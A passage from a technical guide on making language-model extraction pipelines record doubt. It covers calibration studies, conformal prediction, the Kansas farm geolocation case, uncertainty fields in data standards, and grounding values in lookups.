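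Larger models have the same problem. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, University of Zagreb, 2026) put 400 questions to 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A typical question asked what percentage of Germans are extremely conscientious. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. Size did help, with Claude Opus 4.5 reaching 42.6% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reaching 9.5%.

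The intervals became wider at higher reasoning settings, but coverage did not improve significantly. The comparison is slightly imperfect because some models answered different sets of questions at different settings. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, gave no usable answer to 21.5% of the questions at the low setting but answered all of them at the high one.

Web search made some estimates worse. In a smaller trial with 25 questions from each of four datasets, search raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error by 140% and Gemini 3 Pro's by 77%. It made no significant difference to Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.2's median error fell by about half, but with so few questions this could be chance. The paper's methods section lists six models for this trial, but its results cover four. Hobor and colleagues think that search results may interfere with a model's existing knowledge. The questions probably contributed,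 since they asked for statistics that nobody had published in that exact form, so a search could find only related figures. The geocoding tool that made GPT-4.1 worse at placing colonial land grants had much the same problem. Neither result is a reason to avoid looking up a value that a database contains.

Late-2026 models still state intervals that are too narrow. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gave 12 models tables of simulated data and the ability to write and run code, and asked, among other things, how much one variable affects another. Their 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time on both exams. Intervals were a weak point even for GPT-6 Astra, the best of the 12 at questions with a definite right answer. About three quarters of the misses were intervals centred in the right place but too narrow. The models calculated these intervals from data, so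 the result doesn't show how well they would do with a recalled latitude or dose. It suggests, though, that newer models have become better at estimating a value than at judging how far off the estimate might be.

#### Asking about a fixed distance

Michael and colleagues gave 11 models a person's sex and minimum age, asked them to guess the age at death, and then asked how likely the guess was to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. They took the true probabilities from official life tables. For guesses to be within one year, the models averaged 34.2% confidence when the real chance was 9.6%. For within 20 years, they were underconfident, averaging 80.5% when the real chance was 92.0%.

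The average combines two types of model with very different results. Stated confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with the true probability for the five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and 0.48 for the other six. Across all four distances, the reasoning models' stated confidence averaged 53.5%, very close to the average true probability of 54.2%.

A builder could ask about coordinates in the same way, using distances of 1 km and 10 km. The results might be worse. Human lifespans are well documented, so the models may have learned their distribution directly, but there are no published tables of how far a model tends to misplace small lakes.

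### Conformal prediction

If intervals are consistently too narrow, a builder can measure by how much and widen them. Conformal prediction does this with a coverage guarantee and treats the model as a black box. Fernando and colleagues could have used it on the model they trained to turn collectors' notes into coordinates. They gave no measure of uncertainty with those coordinates, although they called such a measure crucial.

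The builder collects n cases with known answers, measures the model's error in each, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. To miss no more than a share α of new cases, the radius is the k-th smallest error, where

k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Take 19 places with known positions, and suppose the model's errors in kilometres are:

0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.7, 2.0, 2.6, 3.3, 4.1, 5.8, 8.2, 47

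For 90% coverage, k = 0.9 × 20 = 18. The 18th smallest error is 8.2 km, so every new coordinate gets a radius of 8.2 km.

Adding a new place to the 19 gives 20 errors. If the new place is like the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 positions in the ranking. It exceeds the radius only if it ranks 19th or 20th, which has a 2 in 20 chance.

A higher target needs more cases. At 95%, k is 19, so the radius becomes the largest error, 47 km. With fewer than 19 cases, k is larger than the number of errors, so the formula gives no radius. A 99% radius needs at least 99 cases. Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 known cases for each model and subject, which is too few for the 95% intervals they were correcting.

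Even with 19 known places, the radius is unreliable, because the 90% coverage is an average over all the sets of places a builder might have picked. About one set in twelve would produce a radius that covers less than 80% of new places. With 199 known places, the true coverage will usually be between 86% and 94%.

#### Widening the model's own intervals

One radius for every place is crude, since a cathedral is easier to locate than a campsite. If the model states its own intervals, conformal prediction can adjust those instead. In the version that Epstein and colleagues used, the error for each known case is how far the truth y lies outside the stated interval:

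s = max(L − y, y − U)

The method then subtracts the k-th smallest s from every lower bound and adds it to every upper bound. This brought the observed coverage of the 99% intervals to 99% and roughly halved their Winkler scores.

Hobor and colleagues made the correction proportional to the width of the stated interval, instead of adding a fixed amount. They divided each error by the width of its stated interval, found the k-th smallest ratio, and made each new interval extend that many stated widths on either side of the estimate. Coverage came close to 95% for most combinations of model and subject. The k-th smallest ratio was usually between 2 and 5. They describe this as a two- to fivefold expansion, but under their formula the expansion is twice that. With a ratio of 2, an estimate of 25% with a stated interval of 20% to 30% gets a new interval of 5% to 45%, which is four times as wide.

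Multiplying a model's stated uncertainties by a correction factor is worthwhile only if they tend to be larger when its errors are larger. Suppose a model states a radius of 0.5 km for a town hall and 5 km for a lake, and the factor is 4. The corrected radii, 2 km and 20 km, still show that the lake is harder to locate. If the stated radii were arbitrary, using a single radius for every place would work just as well.

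#### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the known ones closely enough that shuffling them all together would make no difference, a property statisticians call exchangeability. A new model version, a changed prompt or a move from American addresses to Indian ones breaks this assumption. It can also fail within one country. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products*, a 2026 guide to making maps from satellite data, warns that places close together tend to have similar errors. A builder who tests nineteen places in one valley therefore learns little about errors in the next valley.

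The guarantee is also only an average. Suppose that 90% of a pipeline's addresses are urban and 10% are rural, and that the radius covers 95% of the urban ones but only 45% of the rural ones. Overall coverage is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%

The guarantee holds even though the radius is wrong for more than half of the rural addresses. Coverage can be even worse for rare drugs. If they make up 2% of prescriptions, the dose intervals could miss the correct dose for all of those prescriptions, and a check of overall coverage would still show about 90% as long as the intervals were right for 92% of the prescriptions for common drugs.

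The obvious remedy is to calculate a separate radius for each group. *Spatially-Adaptive Conformal Graph Transformer for Indoor Localization in Wi-Fi Driven Networks* (2026) does this for devices inside buildings by dividing the known positions into regions and ranking the errors within each. *Geometry-Aware Uncertainty Quantification via Conformal Prediction on Manifolds* (2026) instead adjusts the radius to the expected difficulty of each case. In its simulated data on a sphere, typical errors ranged from about 5 degrees in the easy region to 33 in the hard one. The standard method used the same radius for every point and still reached about 90% coverage on average.

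Each group needs enough known cases of its own, at least 9 for 90% coverage and preferably far more. If a rare drug has fewer than 9, the builder can pool the rare drugs into one group. The grouping also has to use information the pipeline has before the answer is known. For example, the pipeline can choose a radius by the type of place named in the text, but not by the true location, which it is meant to find.

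A correct radius may still be useless. An ambulance crew given a point with a radius of 8.2 km will have to call back for directions. The radius also does not limit the damage in the 10% of cases that fall outside it. The worst error in the example was 47 km, and nothing in the method prevents one of 400 km. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* makes this point in general terms: coverage alone does not bound the loss.

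### What replaces an interval for an identifier

An interval makes no sense for an identifier, because the numerical distance between two identifiers means nothing. For example, T78.01 is the ICD-10-CM code for an anaphylactic reaction to peanuts. "T78.01, plus or minus one" would add the codes for reactions to unspecified food and to shellfish, but the model may be choosing between the peanut code and an asthma code in another chapter. A pipeline can instead use a calibrated probability that the identifier is right, a short list of candidates, or a blank.

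#### A calibrated probability

Stated probabilities need correcting too, and the method is straightforward. The builder runs cases with known answers, groups them by stated confidence, and counts how many are right. An invented test of 1,000 diagnosis codes might look like this:

| Stated confidence | Codes | Correct | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 600 | 516 | 86% |
| 70% to 89% | 250 | 160 | 64% |
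| Below 70% | 150 | 45 | 30% |

From then on, the pipeline replaces a stated 95% with 86%. This correction is useful only if the model tends to state higher confidence for right codes than for wrong ones. If all three rows had come out at 72%, the corrected figures would be calibrated, but the pipeline couldn't use them to pick out the codes most likely to be wrong.

A measure called AUROC captures this separation. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The Brier score combines separation and calibration in one figure:

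Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used the Brier score to test 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. A quarter of them required exact recall, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book, which is about as arbitrary as an identifier. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Opus was slightly underconfident on all four types of question, so the best models do have some idea of what they know.

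Five of the 15 models scored worse than the random guesser. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest. Its stated confidence was nearly always either about 25% or above 80%, and it was badly overconfident on the recall questions. A team that switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Flash-Lite to save money could lose a usable confidence signal even if it kept the same prompts.

Michael and colleagues found that models were moderately overconfident across their question sets as a whole, averaging 88% confidence but answering 79% correctly. The models were most overconfident on hard questions and too cautious on easy ones. This is a problem for recalled codes because a correction learned on common diagnoses will be too weak for rare ones. Models also tend to state probabilities as round numbers. Those that don't reason first gave multiples of five 91% of the time, so a pipeline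 may receive hundreds of codes marked 95% with no way to rank them.

A model's stated confidence can be informative even on very hard tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open mathematical conjectures that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and give a probability for each. On the 87 that remained after an audit, these probabilities predicted success with an AUROC of 0.714. The score is modest, but the model had already excluded the problems it considered hopeless, which are the easiest failures to predict.

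It is less clear what stated confidence measures. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that in all four models it tested, stated confidence helped predict when the model would decline to answer, even after allowing for token probabilities. Stated confidence therefore adds information, and a builder who has both signals should test them together. But *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) concludes that the number reflects how firmly a model holds to an answer more than whether the answer is right. Because a model can be firmly committed to a wrong code, the correction has to come from cases with known answers.

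#### A short list of candidates

When a field has a known set of possible codes, conformal prediction can produce a list that contains the right one in, say, 90% of cases. The model gives a probability for each candidate, and a script scales these to total 100%. Each case with a known answer gets a score of 1 minus the probability of the right code. The builder takes the k-th smallest score, q, with k set by the same formula as before. For a new case, the list includes every code with a probability of at least 1 − q.

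Suppose q is 0.88, so the cut-off is 12%. For the boy at the campsite, the model gives 60% to an unspecified food, 25% to peanuts, 10% to shellfish and 5% to other foods. Only unspecified food and peanuts are above the cut-off, so the list contains those two codes. A list with one code means that the model clearly favours that code, while a list of eight means that it has barely narrowed down the options.

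The method depends on the right code being among the model's candidates. If the model leaves it out in more than about 10% of the known cases, q rises to 1 and the list must include every code in the system. Searching the code list first makes such omissions less likely. As with coordinates, the guarantee holds only on average, so the lists may be reliable for asthma and poor for rare disorders. The method is unsuitable for account numbers because a model that can't read one has no sensible second choice.

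#### Leaving the field blank

Models differ enormously in how often they decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not get right:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partial + not attempted)

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. It therefore got about 12% of the questions wrong, more than half of the 21% it did not get right. Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon have hallucination rates of only 4%, which means that when they did not answer correctly, they nearly always declined or gave a partial answer.

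A model can get a low hallucination rate by refusing to answer anything, so a builder should look at accuracy as well. Fable would fill in the most fields correctly, but one of the Gemini models might be better where a wrong identifier does more harm than a blank.

Whether a model admits that it doesn't know something depends a lot on its training. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centred models, reports that all six versions usually say they don't know when they can't answer a factual question correctly. In the same test, most of the other open models and two of the three leading commercial ones mostly guessed.

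The wording of the question matters too. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about concepts that do not exist. They invented an answer 33.4% of the time when asked what the concept meant, but were wrong only 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. A prompt that asks for a patient's diagnosis code implies that there is one, so it may be better to ask first whether the notes support any code. The models in *PhantomBench* that were best at declining to answer about nonexistent concepts also tended to decline more often on real ones.

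*Reported Confidence in LLMs* found that models were more likely to decline short factual questions that they had earlier answered wrongly. This held for every model tested, although the share of questions declined ranged from 9% to 72%. Leban and colleagues found a less encouraging pattern in data analysis. Models that got nearly all the answerable questions right declined only about half of those that the data could not answer.

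A model may also state a low probability and answer anyway. *I-CALM* (2026) reviews evidence that models can give useful confidence estimates when prompted but then fail to act on them. This is a good reason to have the model report its probability and let ordinary code decide whether to use the value.

### Confidence over many steps

An agent may search, read several documents and run a calculation before it fills in a field, and each step adds to the risk of error. If each step is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, 90% of 10-step runs are free of errors, but only 37% of 100-step runs are.

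Lin and colleagues measured how an agent's confidence changes during a run. After each step, the agent stated the probability that its final answer would be right. In the first experiment, Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, answered 300 questions by looking up articles. At the first step its stated probability was 17 percentage points too low on average. By the sixth it was 32 points too high, although few runs lasted that long.

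Averaging over all the steps concealed most of this, because the early and late errors partly cancelled. The standard correction, which recalibrates the probabilities using all steps together, also concealed it. When Lin and colleagues applied it, the average calibration error fell from 0.125 to 0.028, which looks nearly perfect, but the overconfidence barely changed in the late steps, just before the agent gives its answer.

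A stronger model was worse calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 72% of the same questions correctly, against 66% for Qwen, but its calibration error was 0.248, about twice Qwen's, and it was overconfident at every step.

In a longer test, two small open models carried out household tasks in a simulator, with up to 50 steps per task. The number of steps predicted failure better than the models' own forecasts did, because failing runs tended to take more steps. For Qwen3.5-9B, the step count had an AUROC of 0.755, compared with 0.533 for the stated probability. For Llama 3.1 8B, the stated probability had an AUROC of 0.293, so the model was more confident in the runs that failed. Recalibration made Llama's forecasts perfectly calibrated, but useless for spotting a bad run, because nearly all of them became the average success rate.

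For Gemini on the question-answering task, however, stated confidence separated successes from failures better than step count did, probably because most runs were short and of similar length. A builder can find out which signal works better by logging both for a few hundred runs with known outcomes. The correction should then be fitted to probabilities from the point in the run where the pipeline will read them, because a correction fitted to early steps would shift later probabilities in the wrong direction.

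## Designing output fields that can record doubt

A measured radius is useful only if the record has a field for it and the next program reads that field. A well-known case from before language models shows what can happen when the field is missing.

### The Kansas farm

MaxMind sells databases that estimate the locations of IP addresses. For many American IP addresses it knew only the country, so from 2002 it returned a default point near the middle of the country, 38.0000, −97.0000. Pixel Envy's *An IP Mapping Glitch Turned a Kansas Farm Into a Digital Hell* quotes Kashmir Hill, the journalist who traced the consequences. The point was in Joyce Taylor's front yard. By 2016, more than 600 million IP addresses shared it, and 5,000 companies relied on MaxMind's data.

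Taylor was 82, and her nearest neighbour lived a mile away. Ryssdal (2016) reported on the radio programme Marketplace that FBI agents and federal marshals turned up at the farm. Business Insider's *This company made a decision in 2002 that's making life miserable* also lists tax collectors, ambulances and strangers searching the barn. The visitors believed that a scammer, a thief or someone in danger was there.

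The record had no field for a radius. A circle centred on that point would have needed a radius of about 2,600 km to cover the 48 adjoining states, which is too large an area to send an ambulance to. Some MaxMind products did have a radius field. In an email to other network engineers, *GeoIP database issues and the real world consequences*, Maslak (2016) reported finding "accuracy_radius" in the company's documentation that April. MaxMind's *GeoIP Release Notes* (2016) record its addition to the City databases, and the change log for MaxMind's Python software shows it in place by 10 June.

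Beam (2016) said in the same email discussion that a point was returned because customers were paying for a definite answer, not an "unknown". Levine (2025), in *How an internet mapping glitch turned a random Kansas farm*, recalled that the fix was to move the default point to the middle of a nearby lake. That would spare the farm, but a program could still mistake the lake for a real location.

### What existing standards offer

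Museums and herbaria share specimen records in a format called Darwin Core. Its coordinateUncertaintyInMeters field holds the radius of the smallest circle around the given point that contains the whole location. The field should be blank if nobody can estimate the radius, and zero is not a valid entry. A separate field, coordinatePrecision, records how finely the coordinates are stated. For St Anne's Column, whose position is recorded in whole seconds of arc, it would be 0.000278 degrees.

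*Please don't be so certain about your uncertainty*, a post on the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF) forum, argues that a latitude and longitude alone are incomplete data because a point has no size. It also warns about the datum, the model of the Earth's shape that the coordinates refer to. GBIF pools biodiversity records and assumes the datum that GPS uses for any that don't name one. If that assumption is wrong, the point can move by several hundred metres.

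Web maps often use GeoJSON, an internet standard defined in *The GeoJSON Format* (RFC 7946; Doyle, Gillies and colleagues, 2016). According to its note on precision, six decimal places of a degree amount to about 10 centimetres. Developers of the mapping database PostGIS quoted this note in a discussion titled *GeoJSON Precision*, because their software wrote 15 or 16 decimals by default. The fifteenth is worth about a tenth of a nanometre, roughly the width of an atom. One developer suggested a default of eight, since users rarely lower the number themselves. GeoJSON has no standard field for uncertainty. A builder can add an uncertainty radius under "properties", the part of the format for extra information, but other programs won't be set up to read it.

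The health-data standard FHIR is better at recording why a value is missing. As of November 2026, HL7, which maintains the standard, listed 15 possible reasons. They include "asked-unknown" (somebody asked, but the source didn't know) and "not-asked". The difference matters for a child's allergies, because a dispatcher who sees "not-asked" can still ask. Other codes cover system errors and values that don't apply. An HL7 extension attaches the reason to the empty field.

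FHIR quantities can also carry a comparator, such as "<" or "≥", for results outside a measuring device's range. A laboratory that can't detect less than 5 units reports "<5" instead of making up an exact value. None of the comparators means "about", so a caller's "about forty pounds" needs FHIR's range type, which has a low and a high value.

### A poor record and a better one

A poor schema for the invented emergency call has one required field per fact:

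```json
{
  "latitude": 44.318207,
  "weight_kg": 18.1437,
  "diagnosis_code": "T78.01XA",
  "hospital_id": "300417"
}
```

A better schema stores several things about each fact:

| Field | Value | Unit | Uncertainty | Origin | Supporting passage | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latitude | 44.318207 | degrees | 8.2 km radius | recalled | none | estimated |
| Weight | 18 | kg | 16 to 20 | calculated | "about forty pounds" | estimated |
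| Diagnosis code | T78.00XA | none | 86% likely to be right | judged | "he ate some cookies and he can't breathe" | estimated |
| Hospital's ID | blank | none | none | none | none | unknown |

The diagnosis code no longer specifies peanuts, and the hospital's ID is blank because the caller didn't give one. The next program can also use the weight range to calculate an adrenaline dose of 0.16 to 0.20 mg, at 0.01 mg per kg.

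The model needs to write only the value, the passage and the status. The schema can fix the unit. The uncertainty should come from tests on known cases or from a rule such as "callers' guesses at weight may be off by five pounds". When the model marks a value as copied, a script can check this by searching for the value in the passage.

The schema should put the supporting passage before the value. A model writes the fields of a record in order, so it then has to look for evidence before it writes the value.

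#### Checking the supporting passage

Models can usually supply supporting passages that exist in the source. In *Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows* (2026), a system built on a small open model extracted 475 values from scientific papers, and 473 had correctly matching evidence. But a check that compares quotations with the source has to ignore trivial differences. *From Prompt to Variable* (2026), a study of company filings, cites a test of ten models in which only 50.6% of quotations matched the source exactly. Ignoring differences in spacing, typography and capital letters raised this to 95.6%, so a strict comparison would have rejected almost half of the quotations because of these differences alone.

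A matching passage shows only that the words are in the source, not that they support the value. A value the model recalled from memory has no passage to match.

#### Required fields and blanks

Making a field optional allows for missing information, but an absent field is ambiguous. *HUGO-CS* (2026), a dataset extracted from articles about a metal-coating process, describes two explanations for an absent field: the article didn't mention the fact, or the model missed it. It is safer to require every field to appear, allow its value to be null, and require a status.

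The status should come from a short closed list, because models express "no value" in many ways. *A Multi-Layer Reference-Free Completeness Framework for Retrieval Tuning in ESG KPI Extraction* (2026), on company sustainability data, has to test for empty text, "na", "n/a", "null", "none", "nan", objects containing only these values, and, for numerical questions, answers without digits.

"Unknown" and "failed" should be separate entries. *Agentic induction of common data elements and information extraction* (2026) describes a working example that fills in 53 fields from summaries of cancer cases, with one request per field. The model may answer "unknown" to a numerical question or return an empty list for a category. Any other answer needs a passage that occurs in the summary. If an answer fails the checks, the program returns it to the model with the error message, for up to three attempts.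 After that it leaves the field out and logs the failure, so nobody mistakes a technical problem for a fact the doctors didn't report. (The program has a gap: it doesn't check that numerical answers are numbers.)

An "unknown" can be wrong even when it is recorded correctly. *From Prompt to Variable* cites an audit of 220 filings in which all four models had found no financial threshold of a certain kind. A fuller reading found one in 16 of the filings, and every miss came from a pipeline rule that all the models shared.

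#### "None of these"

A field with a closed list needs both "none of these" and "unknown" as options. "None of these" means the notes name a condition that isn't on the list, while "unknown" means the notes don't give a clear answer. If "none of these" becomes common, the list is probably missing a category.

#### Rounding or a radius

Rounding is a poor substitute for a radius. Most programs treat 38 and 38.0000 as the same number, so giving the Kansas default in whole degrees would not have spared Taylor any visits. Rounding a latitude to one decimal place can also move the point by 5.6 km, which is a lot to add to an error of 8.2 km. If the record has a radius, the builder should store enough digits that rounding adds almost nothing to the error, and display a rounded figure to people. If the receiving system has no field for a radius, rounding is better than nothing, because a person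 who sees "44.3" may suspect that it is approximate.

### Does allowing blanks reduce invented values?

Allowing blanks helps some models enormously and others hardly at all. *PhantomFill* showed models a social media post with thousands of likes but no visible replies, then asked how people had reacted. These are the shares of answers that invented a reaction:

| Model | Prose | Schema with "insufficient evidence" | Required fields only |
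|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Eight smaller open models | 65–100% | 92–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 stopped inventing reactions when each field had an extra option for expressing doubt. The open models mostly ignored the option, but they also invented reactions in prose, so the form was not their main problem. Haiku invented no reactions when the fields were required, but only because it refused to fill in the form in all 40 trials. It explained why in prose, which a pipeline would treat as a crash. When the form allowed it to express doubt, Haiku usually filled it in and invented a reaction.

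Constrained decoding, which guarantees output that fits the schema, did not make the open models use the option. In about 200 trials with five of these models, none chose "insufficient evidence" or null for the three fields that described the reaction. They were able to write the option, because they chose it 12 times for a fourth field, on how controversial the post was.

How often a model invents an answer also depends on the subject. Sonnet invented a crowd's opinion 90% of the time but never invented the words of a customer whose call had no transcript. Builders should therefore test the option to record doubt on their own pipeline's fields, using cases with the evidence removed.

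The same tendency appears with real documents. *Demystifying Funding* (2026) describes a system that extracts details from British research funding calls and can return null. Its best version was 87.7% accurate, and in 47 of its 60 errors it gave a value where the right answer was null. In 17 of those 47, the value belonged to another field, such as the total budget in place of the maximum award. The other 30 were hallucinations. In only four errors, the system returned null when it should have given a value.

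*VAREX* (2026), a test of document extraction, found the opposite problem in some models with under 4 billion parameters, which produced well-formed records with most fields empty. Others returned a copy of the schema instead of data, especially when the schema used JSON Schema's reusable definitions. Writing the definitions out in full avoids this.

### Do strict formats lower accuracy?

The evidence conflicts on whether models reason less well when they must answer in a format such as JSON, mainly because researchers have tested different models on tasks and schemas of very different difficulty. *Let Me Speak Freely* (2024) started the debate by reporting that reasoning got worse. *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found no causal effect on GPT-4o in 43 of 48 scenarios. It also cites a critic who blamed the earlier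 result on prompts that weren't comparable.

The 48 scenarios are 24 combinations of task and format, each judged at two significance levels. At the usual 5% level, only two combinations show an effect, about what chance would produce, and one of those is an improvement. However, some of the tests were too small to rule out a modest loss.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that asking for a format lowered the scores of six open models by roughly 1 to 7 percentage points on average, but caused little or no loss in three of four commercial models. One of those three, Claude Haiku 4.5, did slightly better at competition mathematics in JSON. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026), however, reports that the same model fell from 88.7% to 52.5% on similar problems.

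The schemas probably explain most of this difference. Lee and colleagues asked for only the reasoning and the answer. Fan's instructions were 1,774 characters long and required separate fields for the known values, the approach and a check of each step. Under Fan's schema, many of Haiku's answers hit the length limit before they were finished. The limit doesn't explain all of the loss, since GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even with four times the allowance. The stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost almost nothing, and on easy school problems JSON changed no model's score by more than four points.

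Researchers also disagree about whether requesting a format or enforcing it does more damage. Lee and colleagues attribute an average loss of 3.9 points to the request and 1.6 to enforcement. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that enforcement mattered more, but that result comes largely from Llama 3.1 8B, which lost 25.3 points. Qwen3-8B, the only model in both studies, lost no more than a few points to enforcement in either. In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo found that enforcement often helped models that had only been pretrained and often hurt those trained to follow instructions.

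Most of these tests used puzzles and mathematics, which need more reasoning than copying a weight from a call. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested extraction with six leading models of late 2025 on 35 documents, from résumés of about three pages to loan agreements averaging 137. Turning on the providers' strict modes, which are meant to guarantee valid output, reduced the share of valid outputs from 51% to 37%. Nearly all of the drop came from the résumé schema, which every provider rejected as too complex. Without the résumés, the figures are 48% and 46%. Accuracy moved in both directions, with GPT-5 falling from 86.9% to 70.0% on loan agreements and GPT-5.2 rising from 6.2% to 51.0% on research papers.

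No model produced a valid record for a schema with 369 fields, in either mode. Ferguson and colleagues found that the amount of output predicted failure better than the length of the document did. This is a drawback of the better record above, which makes the model write three entries per fact instead of one. A builder can reduce the output per request by splitting a large schema across several requests and asking for passages only where an error would matter.

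If a format lowers accuracy, the model can answer in prose first and convert the answer afterwards. In tests by Lee and colleagues, this significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in two. However, it requires a second call, and the conversion can introduce copying errors. Letting the model reason before it writes the record helped about as often but worsened results in 11 of the 72 comparisons.

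### When the model makes up the uncertainty

A model that has to fill in a radius will write one, for the same reasons it writes a latitude. People do this too. In the email discussion about the Kansas farm, one engineer suggested returning something like 38.0 ± 2, −97.0 ± 10. The range was only an illustration, but covering the 48 contiguous states would take about ± 13 and ± 30. A program that received the narrower range would have ruled out both New York and Los Angeles.

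The remedy is to have the model choose the kind of place from a closed list, such as street address, village or lake. The program then inserts the uncertainty radius measured for that kind of place, so the model never writes the number. If a system already collects radii from a model, counting how often each value appears can show whether they are useful. If nearly every place, from cathedrals to campsites, has a radius of 100 metres, the column contains almost no information about which points to doubt.

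### When the next program drops the uncertainty

Software that passes on a location can drop its accuracy radius. Django, a popular toolkit for building websites, can look up locations in MaxMind's databases, but its results left out the accuracy radius that MaxMind supplied until Pope asked the developers to include it. Websites that relied on those results therefore got the coordinates without the radius.

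GBIF had a similar fault. trobertson (2015), in *CoordinateUncertaintyInMeters is lost in the interpreted view*, reported that museums' uncertainty figures were missing from the processed version of their records. The fix took nine months. In GBIF's *Issue 15632*, an uncertainty of 10 metres appeared in a field called coordinateAccuracy, and a user reasonably read it as 10 degrees, which is over 1,000 km.

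A name like coordinateUncertaintyInMeters prevents that confusion. To keep the radius from being lost, the builder can store it with the point in a single object and have the receiving program reject any point without a radius. The builder can also send a test record with an unusual radius, such as 7,313 metres, through the whole chain after every update and check that the same number comes out.

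Some receiving systems belong to other organisations and can't be changed. For those, the sending program should leave the coordinates blank whenever the radius is too large for the intended use. If the status gets lost, the dispatcher sees an empty field and asks the caller for directions.

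## Replacing the model's memory with lookups and calculations

Many of the values that a model recalls badly are already in a database somewhere, so a pipeline doesn't always have to choose between a guess and a blank. Grounding means taking a value from a database, a document or a calculation instead of from the model's memory. The right method depends on where the value would otherwise have come from:

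- Look up what the model would recall.
- Let ordinary code carry across what the model would copy.
- Run a program for what the model would calculate.
- Leave the model only what needs judgement.

For the invented emergency call, the rule divides the work like this:

| Field | How the pipeline fills it |
|---|---|
| Incident number | Code copies it from the call log |
| Age | The model finds "six-year-old" in the transcript and code extracts the number |
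| Weight | The model finds "about forty pounds" and a program converts it |
| Latitude and longitude | The model finds the lake's name and a gazetteer supplies the position |
| Receiving hospital's ID | A program searches a directory of hospitals near that position |
| Priority | The model judges it |
| Diagnosis code | The model picks a description from a list and code writes the matching identifier |
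| Adrenaline dose | A program multiplies the weight by a rate from a drug reference |

In several of these rows, the model still has to pick out what to look up, because a caller's words don't arrive in labelled fields. If it picks the wrong lake, the gazetteer returns that lake's exact coordinates.

### Sorting the fields

Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a team that sorted its fields in this way to turn industrial shift logs into summaries for the next crew and for a compliance dashboard. In its first version, the team gave the model a whole log and asked for a whole summary. Every summary was valid JSON, but each had at least one required section missing or empty.

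The team then listed every output field in a spreadsheet and asked whether its value already existed in the input. This took hours rather than days, and more than half of the fields passed, including timestamps, severity levels and record IDs. The rest needed interpretation, such as whether a fault was still active at the end of the shift. The new pipeline had four passes:

1. Code copies every field that has a source and puts the events in order.
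2. The model classifies each record and assigns it to a section, giving the record's ID with each answer.
3. Code uses the IDs to merge the two. It builds each record from the source and adds only the fields that needed the model. If the model has also returned a different severity, the code keeps the original and logs the conflict.
4. The model links each conclusion to the records that support it.

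The share of complete summaries rose from 0% to 47%. All the remaining failures came from shifts in which the operator had logged no system conditions, so the team had the pipeline write an entry recording what it had examined and that it had found nothing. That raised the share to 73%, and further fixes of the same kind raised it to 100%.

These figures come from 15 synthetic logs and measure only whether the sections were present, not whether the model's classifications were right. Microsoft calls the fourth pass the least validated. The copied fields matched their source in every test, as they should when code copies them. Even so, it is worth spending a few hours with a spreadsheet to cut the number of fields the model writes by more than half.

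### Looking up places

LimoBench, the test by Choudhary and colleagues, measures how much map tools help. It has 82 questions about West Lafayette, Indiana. The main results come from 70 of them, ten for each of seven operations:

- finding a place's coordinates (geocoding)
- naming the place at a coordinate (reverse geocoding)
- giving the compass direction from one place to another
- measuring a route
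- listing the places in an area
- listing the nearest places of some kind
- pairing up places that are close together

A coordinate counts as correct if it is within 50 metres of the true point, and a route counts as correct if its length is within 1% of the true length. The overall scores average all seven operations, so they don't measure geocoding alone.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best without tools and scored 12.0%. These are the results for four other models, with and without Limo, the set of map tools that the team built:

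| Model | Without tools | With Limo |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 11.5% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.4% | 100.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 99.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0% | 73.6% |

Even Luna's 3.1% overstates how well it did. Compass directions account for 2.9 of the 3.1 points. Luna got 20% of them right, and guessing among eight directions would get 12.5% right on average.

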